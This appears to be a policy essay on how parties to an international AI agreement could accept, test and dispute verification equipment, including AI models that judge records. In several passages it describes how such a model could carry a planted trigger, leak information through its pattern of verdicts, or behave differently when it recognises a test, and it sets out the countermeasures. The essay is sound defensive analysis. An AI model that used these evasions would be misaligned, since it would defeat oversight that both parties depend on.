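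If each party uses its own model, neither has to search the other's for backdoors. Cankaya would have each party treat software as untrusted unless it made the software at home or can verify it mathematically, and nobody can fully verify a large language model mathematically. With separate models, the inspector can believe a verdict of "no violation", and the host a verdict of "violation", because each party's own model agrees. The inspector could also keep its model secret, so the host couldn't test different wordings on a copy to find one the model misses. Shumailov and colleagues warn that open models make such testing easier.

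The difficulty is settling disagreements between the models without showing the records to people. Suppose each model misjudges 1 per cent of records, their mistakes are independent, and the parties check 3,000 records a day. Both models would be wrong about the same record roughly once every three days, but they would disagree on about 59 records a day (author's calculation). If the models were trained on similar text, they would disagree less often but make more of the same mistakes. A host could also try to plant a trigger in the inspector's model by publishing text that its developers were likely to collect for training.

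Limiting the model's output to "yes" or "no" protects the host's secrets better than telling the model not to reveal them. A simple circuit outside the model can enforce the limit, and the parties can test that circuit like any other hardware. But the limit doesn't make the answer correct, and a rigged model could still pass hidden information through its choice of answers. The limit also hides the model's reasons, so the inspector can't tell whether a "yes" came from a real violation or from a strange phrase in an innocent conversation.

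Every change to the locked version requires another test, even a one-word change to the prompt. Negotiators can rewrite a rule in minutes, but they still have to test the result, which removes part of the model's appeal. By the same calculation as for the tap, showing that a model makes fewer than one mistake in 1,000 takes about 3,000 cases without an error. With monthly updates, the parties would need about 36,000 new cases a year, because cases are no longer secret once both sides have seen them. They could save some work by running the old and new versions on the same stored evidence and studying the records on which the verdict changed. This would reveal many accidental changes, but not a trigger that is absent from the stored evidence.

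### What a test can settle

Some properties of a model-based tool depend only on its files and the equipment around it, and these are nearly as easy to test as a tap. Others are harder to test because they depend on how the model responds to evidence it has not yet been given.

| Property | What a test before use can establish | What the parties must keep checking |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, prompt and set-up | An exact match, by hash | The hash before each session |
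| Output limited to an agreed verdict | That a separate circuit blocks everything else | The circuit's condition, and the pattern of verdicts |
| No memory between records | That a reset erases the working memory | That each reset takes place |
| Same verdict for the same evidence | An exact repeat under recorded conditions | A sample of repeats |
| Accuracy | The error rate on cases like those in the test | New secret cases, as the evidence changes |
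| Same behaviour in tests and in use | Very little if the model can recognise a test | Secret cases mixed with real evidence |
| Resistance to misleading evidence | That known tricks fail | New attempts by people paid to fool the model |
| No hidden trigger or bias | That known search methods found nothing | New search methods as researchers develop them |

Mixing secret cases with real evidence is the most useful of the continuing checks, because it tests the model under the conditions in which the parties rely on it. The inspector would prepare some records with known violations and add them to the daily sample without telling the host which ones. If the model missed more of them than it had in the acceptance test, the parties would know that the test no longer described its performance. The host would need a guarantee that no one could later mistake a planted violation for a real one.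 The inspector could provide this by committing to a hash of each planted record beforehand.

A model does have one advantage over a detector if search methods improve after the parties have accepted it. A detector's past readings may be worthless if someone later finds a hidden switch. With a model, the parties can keep the exact version, and the host can keep the evidence for an agreed period. If an examiner discovers a trigger two years later, the parties can run a different model on the old records and see what the first one missed. A host that planted a backdoor would therefore risk being caught by any search method invented while those records still existed.

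## Who declares a tool accepted, and how criteria change

Suppose a network tap passes every test the parties agreed on, and the host's security service still refuses to let it into the data centre. The service suspects the tap could leak secrets in a way the tests don't cover. It won't explain how, because that would tell the inspector which attacks it knows about. The inspector can't tell whether the fear is genuine or the host just wants a few more months without monitoring. The rule for admitting equipment determines what happens next.

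### When a tool passes and a party still refuses it

Under automatic acceptance, the tap is approved as soon as the results meet the pass marks, and the security service has no say. The host's guards can still keep the tap out. At Votkinsk, American inspectors believed they had a right to scan the missiles, but three railcars left without a scan. Keeping out an approved tap would break the agreement, however, so it would be clear that the host was at fault, which matters to a government deciding how to respond.

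Somebody still has to declare that the tap passed. If both parties' laboratories must sign the test report, either can block the tap by not signing, as the United States briefly did with a Russian aircraft under Open Skies. Blocking is easy to prevent when a test compares bits, since anyone can read the result from a shared record. It is harder to prevent when a laboratory has to judge whether a dismantled tap contains anything suspicious, because the laboratory could never finish. The agreement would need a deadline after which a missing report no longer delays the tap. Even then, the host's security service may be right that the tap leaks, and the host would have to choose between installing it and breaking the agreement.

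Chemical weapons inspectors already work under something close to automatic acceptance. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, OPCW (2026), told its members in a notice that its secretariat had bought more inspection equipment that met requirements they had approved in 2010. The secretariat intended to start using it 30 days later. Members should have access to each item to learn how it works, but the secretariat did not ask for their approval. The arrangement depends on the secretariat buying the equipment, because a host would be more suspicious of a tap bought by a rival's intelligence service.

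Under a second possible rule, the parties accept the tap unless one of them objects on technical grounds by a deadline. The host's security service might have 30 days to name a criterion the tap failed or describe an attack that another laboratory can reproduce. A service that knows of a real attack must then reveal it or accept the tap. To avoid revealing the attack to the inspector, the parties could let the service demonstrate it to a third party on a spare tap. The inspector would learn that the tap leaks but not how, and might have to replace a whole module to remove a flaw it can't identify. The service could also raise a new objection at every deadline, so the parties should require all objections at once and allow later ones only for newly discovered attacks.

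The parties also have to decide what happens to the tap while they disagree about it. Under the INF rules, both sides had to explain a disputed item in writing, but the item stayed behind until the dispute was settled, so a weak objection kept it out as effectively as a good one. As a compromise, the tap could run during the dispute, with its hashes stored under joint seal inside the building. If the objection failed, the inspector would receive the hashes and could still check the traffic from that period, provided the host had kept it.

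Alternatively, a technical body could vote. Two parties alone would split evenly, so the body needs outsiders. Suppose each party appoints two members and they jointly choose three outsiders. If admitting the tap takes four votes, the inspector's side has to convince two of the three outsiders. If admission takes five votes, the inspector's side has to convince all three, and the host can block the tap by persuading one. The security service would have to present its case to outsiders it may not trust with secrets, and if it lost, the host would be in the same position as under automatic acceptance.

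A party can also disable the body that accepts tools instead of disputing a tool. The United States did this to the World Trade Organization's appeals body in 2019 by blocking new appointments until too few judges remained. An agreement would therefore need a way to fill empty seats without requiring both parties' consent.

Voting is more natural in a treaty with many members. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention (Irish Treaty Series, 2000), the members' conference tries to reach consensus on matters of substance. If it still can't after a 24-hour delay, two thirds of the members present and voting can decide. The United States, Russia and China all belong to the convention, so each has accepted that others can outvote it on inspection equipment for chemical plants, but they might not accept this for their most valuable computers.

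If approval must be unanimous, the security service can keep the tap out by refusing, without giving a reason. This best protects the host against a leak that nobody has described yet. But the host loses nothing by the refusal, and the inspector goes without evidence for as long as it lasts.

The parties can keep the veto but attach a penalty to using it, as the INF agreement did at Magna, where a delay would have obliged the United States to keep showing its missile stages to Soviet inspectors. A host that refused a tap might have to limit the speed of its chips' outside connections, or switch some chips off, until it accepted one. The host's security service would then have to convince its own government that avoiding the tap's risk justified the lost computing.

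A deadline for objections seems the best rule for accepting a tap, because most of the tap's criteria are exact and the host can check every hash before releasing it. A host will probably insist on a veto over the evaluation clusters, because they handle the conversations themselves, so the parties would need to negotiate the consequences the host would face for using it.

### Reasons to fix the criteria early

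Once a tool exists, each party can work out whom a test favours. A host that has examined a tap knows which pass mark the tap would narrowly miss, and can argue for it. Before the tap exists, the host has less to gain from changing the pass mark. The treaty record supports this. The old Open Skies resolution limit left American officials little room to argue against Russia's digital cameras, while the lack of an agreed acceptance test at Votkinsk left plenty of room for argument. Agreeing on criteria early narrows the argument, but a party can still delay.

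Publishing criteria early also lets developers design equipment to meet them. OPCW's *Invitation to National Authorities of States Parties to Familiarise Themselves* (2021) announced purchases under the same 2010 requirements as the 2026 notice, again with 30 days' warning. Suppliers have therefore been able to work from one document for about 16 years. But much of what chemical inspectors use, such as protective suits and gas detectors, already had other buyers. The treaty record has no clear case in which published criteria led engineers to invent a device. Criteria might still help the few engineers working on AI verification decide what to measure first, and give governments a defined piece of work to pay for.

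Adoption should be faster too, because the parties don't have to negotiate over each product. The OPCW's 30 days are short compared with the time its members need to change the rules themselves. According to the Government of Canada's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2021), the United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed an addition in October 2018 to the convention's list of the most strictly controlled chemicals. The conference adopted it in November 2019, more than thirteen months later.

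None of this helps if the main agreement fails. In February 1998, negotiators trying to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention had a five-page draft, the UN's *List of approved investigation/visit equipment* (1998). The negotiations collapsed in 2001, and the inspections never came into being.

### Reasons to wait

Parties that write criteria early may not understand the technology they are regulating. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them. *Verification for International AI Governance* plans for the possibility that better algorithms will get far more out of the same chips. Such progress could undermine a limit that looked safe when it was chosen. For example, if engineers learned to fit the abilities of a one-terabyte model into ten gigabytes, the smaller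 model would take about two and a half years to leak at 1,000 bits a second, instead of 250 (author's calculation).

The treaty record suggests that this problem is worst for lists of products, like those in the INF agreement, and milder for performance limits, like those in Open Skies. But a limit can lose some of its value even while it remains easy to apply. By 2017 satellite companies were selling pictures almost as sharp as Open Skies allowed, so the flights had less of an advantage over images that members could buy.

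Negotiators may also draft criteria to suit their own industries. A government with advanced chip factories could demand that every tap use chips with a fully domestic supply chain, knowing that its rival couldn't make them. Writing the criteria early doesn't prevent this, since governments know their industries' strengths long before a product exists. Reciprocity gives some protection, because if each country is both host and inspector, a country whose rule keeps out foreign taps also keeps its own taps out of the other country. That protection is weaker if one country has far more data centres to inspect than the other.

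Another objection is that suppliers will design for the test. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, warns that a party that knows a test's detailed content can "teach to the test", passing it while defying its purpose. The harm depends on whether the test measures what the parties want. An aircraft set up to achieve exactly 30 centimetres gave the Open Skies members what they had asked for. A tap designed to pass one particular search for trojans is worse, because its supplier would hide an alteration in a place that search doesn't cover. The parties can therefore publish the performance tests and keep some of the searches secret.

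Past treaties are least useful as a guide to handling newly discovered attacks. Suppose a 2012 agreement had accepted any chip whose wiring matched its design. Within two years, researchers had published trojans that leave the wiring unchanged, and chips containing them would still have passed. Cankaya adds that attackers can practise in secret on copies of the equipment and use only the attacks that work reliably. Older treaties mostly avoided this problem because their instruments were simple or both sides could see the results, though Open Skies did let a member that doubted a sensor ask for a demonstration flight. An AI agreement would need to let the parties reopen the acceptance criteria themselves, since a new attack could affect every tap of the same design.

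### Provisions for changing the criteria

The parties can avoid some revisions by specifying performance instead of products. Each requirement also needs an agreed method of measurement, as the Open Skies limit on radar did. The OPCW's members still had to update their requirements, whose first version dated from 1997. According to the OPCW's 2010 decision, the organisation's scientific advisers discussed the update at two sessions, and the secretariat sent a proposal to the executive council in March 2010. Several members suggested changes that went into the text, and the conference approved it that November.

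Thirteen years between versions would be far too long for some AI criteria. Amodo Design's memory wipe works only while a host's hardware is less than 1.6 times as fast as the parties assume. If the fastest available hashing speed doubled every two years, that margin would last about 16 months (author's calculation). The agreement could set an expiry date for such a number but not for stable requirements, such as the rule that only hashes may leave the tap. ISO reviews its standards at least every five years, and that schedule might suit the stable requirements.

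Approvals of individual tools can expire as well. If monitoring stops when an approval runs out, the host has a reason to delay the retest. The parties could let the tool continue for a fixed period while they retest it. After that, a host that failed to cooperate would lose connection speed or computing time, as it would for a veto.

If the host suspects that a tap is leaking secrets, it should be able to suspend the tap immediately, without waiting for a committee, provided it describes the problem within a few days. The suspension ends if a technical body doesn't confirm the problem within, say, two weeks. Two false alarms a year would leave the data centre unmonitored for 28 days, enough time for a host to do a lot of undeclared work. To reduce this gap, the tap could keep recording under seal during a suspension. If the suspected leak bypassed the tap's normal output, the host could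 disconnect the affected chips instead.

The Chemical Weapons Convention puts the burden on whoever wants to stop an inspection. When a member country demands a challenge inspection (a short-notice inspection of a suspected violation), the executive council can stop it only if three quarters of all its members agree within 12 hours. A host can't recover a leaked secret, so there is a case for reversing that burden during the first days after someone finds a leak. After that, the host should have to show that the danger is real.

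If the flaw is that the tap misses some traffic, switching it off would only make things worse for inspectors. They would instead need extra checks, such as more frequent memory wipes, until a repaired tap passed.

The agreement should also specify which changes require a retest. Replacing a module with a certified spare might need only a comparison of its configuration and a short trial, while a new attack could require retesting every module it might affect. The evaluation software is easier to update because the parties can run a new version on stored records.

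Finally, the parties need a way to change the criteria without renegotiating the whole agreement. The Chemical Weapons Convention has two routes. An ordinary amendment fails if any member votes against it at the amendment conference, and every member that voted for it must then ratify it. Changes to the annexes that concern only administrative or technical matters can take a shorter route:

1. The executive council studies the proposal and makes a recommendation within 90 days.
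2. If the council recommends the change and no member objects within another 90 days, the change is approved.
3. If a member objects, the conference decides at its next session.
4. An approved change normally takes effect 180 days after the members receive notice of the approval.

The shorter route therefore takes about a year even when nobody objects. The 2018 chemicals proposal went to the conference, which under these rules means somebody had objected to the council's recommendation. The objection led to a decision instead of blocking the proposal, which is the most useful feature of the procedure for an agreement on AI. But the parties to an AI agreement would need much shorter deadlines when responding to a new attack.

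They would also have to list the numbers that the short route can change. The number of test trials is a safe choice. Raising the number of bits per second that may leak from a tap makes the host give up more secrecy, even though the change looks equally technical, so a host would reasonably want a veto over it. An inspector would want a veto over any increase in the traffic the tap may miss.

### Deciding whether a fault was an accident

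A failed check doesn't show whether the equipment malfunctioned or the inspected party cheated, which Cankaya calls the attribution problem. If the inspector always accepts "malfunction" as an explanation, cheating becomes less risky, but if it treats every bug as a violation, the agreement will soon collapse. Cankaya cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

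He leaves the steps of an investigation open and asks for ideas from people who have worked on nuclear, chemical and biological verification. One possible procedure, put together here from features of his design and of earlier treaties, would reveal a little more at each step:

1. The parties seal the equipment and the host produces the original traffic. If the traffic is missing or doesn't match its hash, the host has failed the check and the procedure ends.
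2. Each cluster repeats the calculation. A random memory error will almost certainly disappear.
3. Engineers replace one device or software version at a time. If the mismatch disappears after a replacement, the part they removed is the likely cause, and its supplier has to answer for it.
4. The host may correct its records once. An employee might have entered the wrong software version, but unlimited corrections would let a dishonest host keep trying explanations until one fitted.
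5. The inspector checks more work from the same chips, the same users and the same hours. A faulty chip should affect unrelated requests, whereas violations are more likely to share a user or a subject.
6. Examiners from both parties and a third country read the disputed record inside the evaluation environment and release only their finding.

Each step needs a deadline, and if a party refuses to take part, the finding should go against it. Otherwise a guilty host could prevent any finding by stopping at the third step. The Chemical Weapons Convention sets a precedent for such deadlines by giving a member ten days to answer another member's request to clarify a possible violation.

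The parties can't go through all six steps for every mismatch. Suppose that honest equipment produces an average of three false alarms a day, which occur independently. If the parties started a full investigation whenever there were ten or more alarms in a day, they would investigate honest equipment only about once every two and a half years. A host whose violations added an average of three alarms a day would reach ten on about one day in 12. One that added an average of only one a day would reach ten about once every four months, so the parties should also watch monthly totals (author's calculations). A deliberate cheat could still keep its violations below both limits, so the inspector would also have to examine a few ordinary alarms in full, chosen at random.

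Some investigations will end without a clear answer. The agreement could require the party responsible for the equipment to replace it or accept more checks after a certain number of unexplained faults. This would inconvenience an honest party with unreliable equipment, but it would stop a dishonest one from using malfunctions as cover indefinitely. By American accounts, Russian specialists in the 1990s and 2000s expected evaluation to eliminate risk. A government with that expectation might find an unexplained fault harder to tolerate than the other party does.

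### Bodies that could hold the criteria

As of early December 2026, no government, standards body or AI institute is known to have adopted acceptance criteria for equipment that would verify an international AI agreement. Several bodies could eventually take responsibility for them, but their work so far concerns other things.

The most obvious candidate is the dialogue that the United States and China announced in September 2026. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that it would meet by November. The two governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), both describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents, although the Americans call the subject "super intelligence" and the Chinese call it AI. Neither quoted passage mentions verification.

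Before the November meeting in Shenzhen, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the talks a somewhat more technical agenda. According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, it included sharing good practices for testing advanced models. Afterwards, Bessent said the two presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement included this agreement. Engineers therefore have no text from which to derive a requirement.

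The first threshold that both governments have to agree on may be the one for the incident channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says that each country would first need companies to report serious incidents at home. The governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and they would probably need dedicated technical staff. Those staff could later work on criteria for equipment. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that current relations allow.

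The White House accord signed in the same month covers companies rather than rival states. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a voluntary arrangement of internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it creates no common auditor and prescribes no single testing method, and the companies will meet regularly to set standards. The companies being examined therefore write the tests, and have obvious opportunities to write them in their own favor.

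On 3 December, the companies agreed on dates with the administration. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that they are to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The auditors may therefore start work before they have standards to apply. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors. Her company sells such assessments and could gain from stricter rules about who may carry them out, but the question is fair when each company chooses its own auditor.

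State registers of auditors could partly settle who declares a tool accepted. A California bill introduced in 2025, AB 1405, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency before certain audits. Such a register can identify who is allowed to examine a company, but it wouldn't establish what a network tap must do, and a foreign government would have little reason to rely on it.

Standards bodies have more relevant experience. China and Russia belong to ISO, although neither has joined the arrangement for recognising Common Criteria certificates. ISO normally adopts a standard if two thirds of the committee's participating members vote for it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against, so one country can't block it alone. Its 2025 standard ISO/IEC 42006 sets requirements for organisations that audit how companies manage AI. A standard for network taps could go through the same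 process, but governments would have to agree separately to admit taps that met it.

AI security institutes are closest to the practical work. Harack describes a demonstration by Britain's AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined, who inspected code together and then ran it on private data from more than one organisation. He thinks others could use the approach at scale today for commercial models. But it relies on security features in commercial chips, and he doubts these would withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. China was not a founding member of the international network of such institutes that governments set up in 2024. The institutes could develop and publish tests, but a body that approves equipment for use between the United States and China would need Chinese members.
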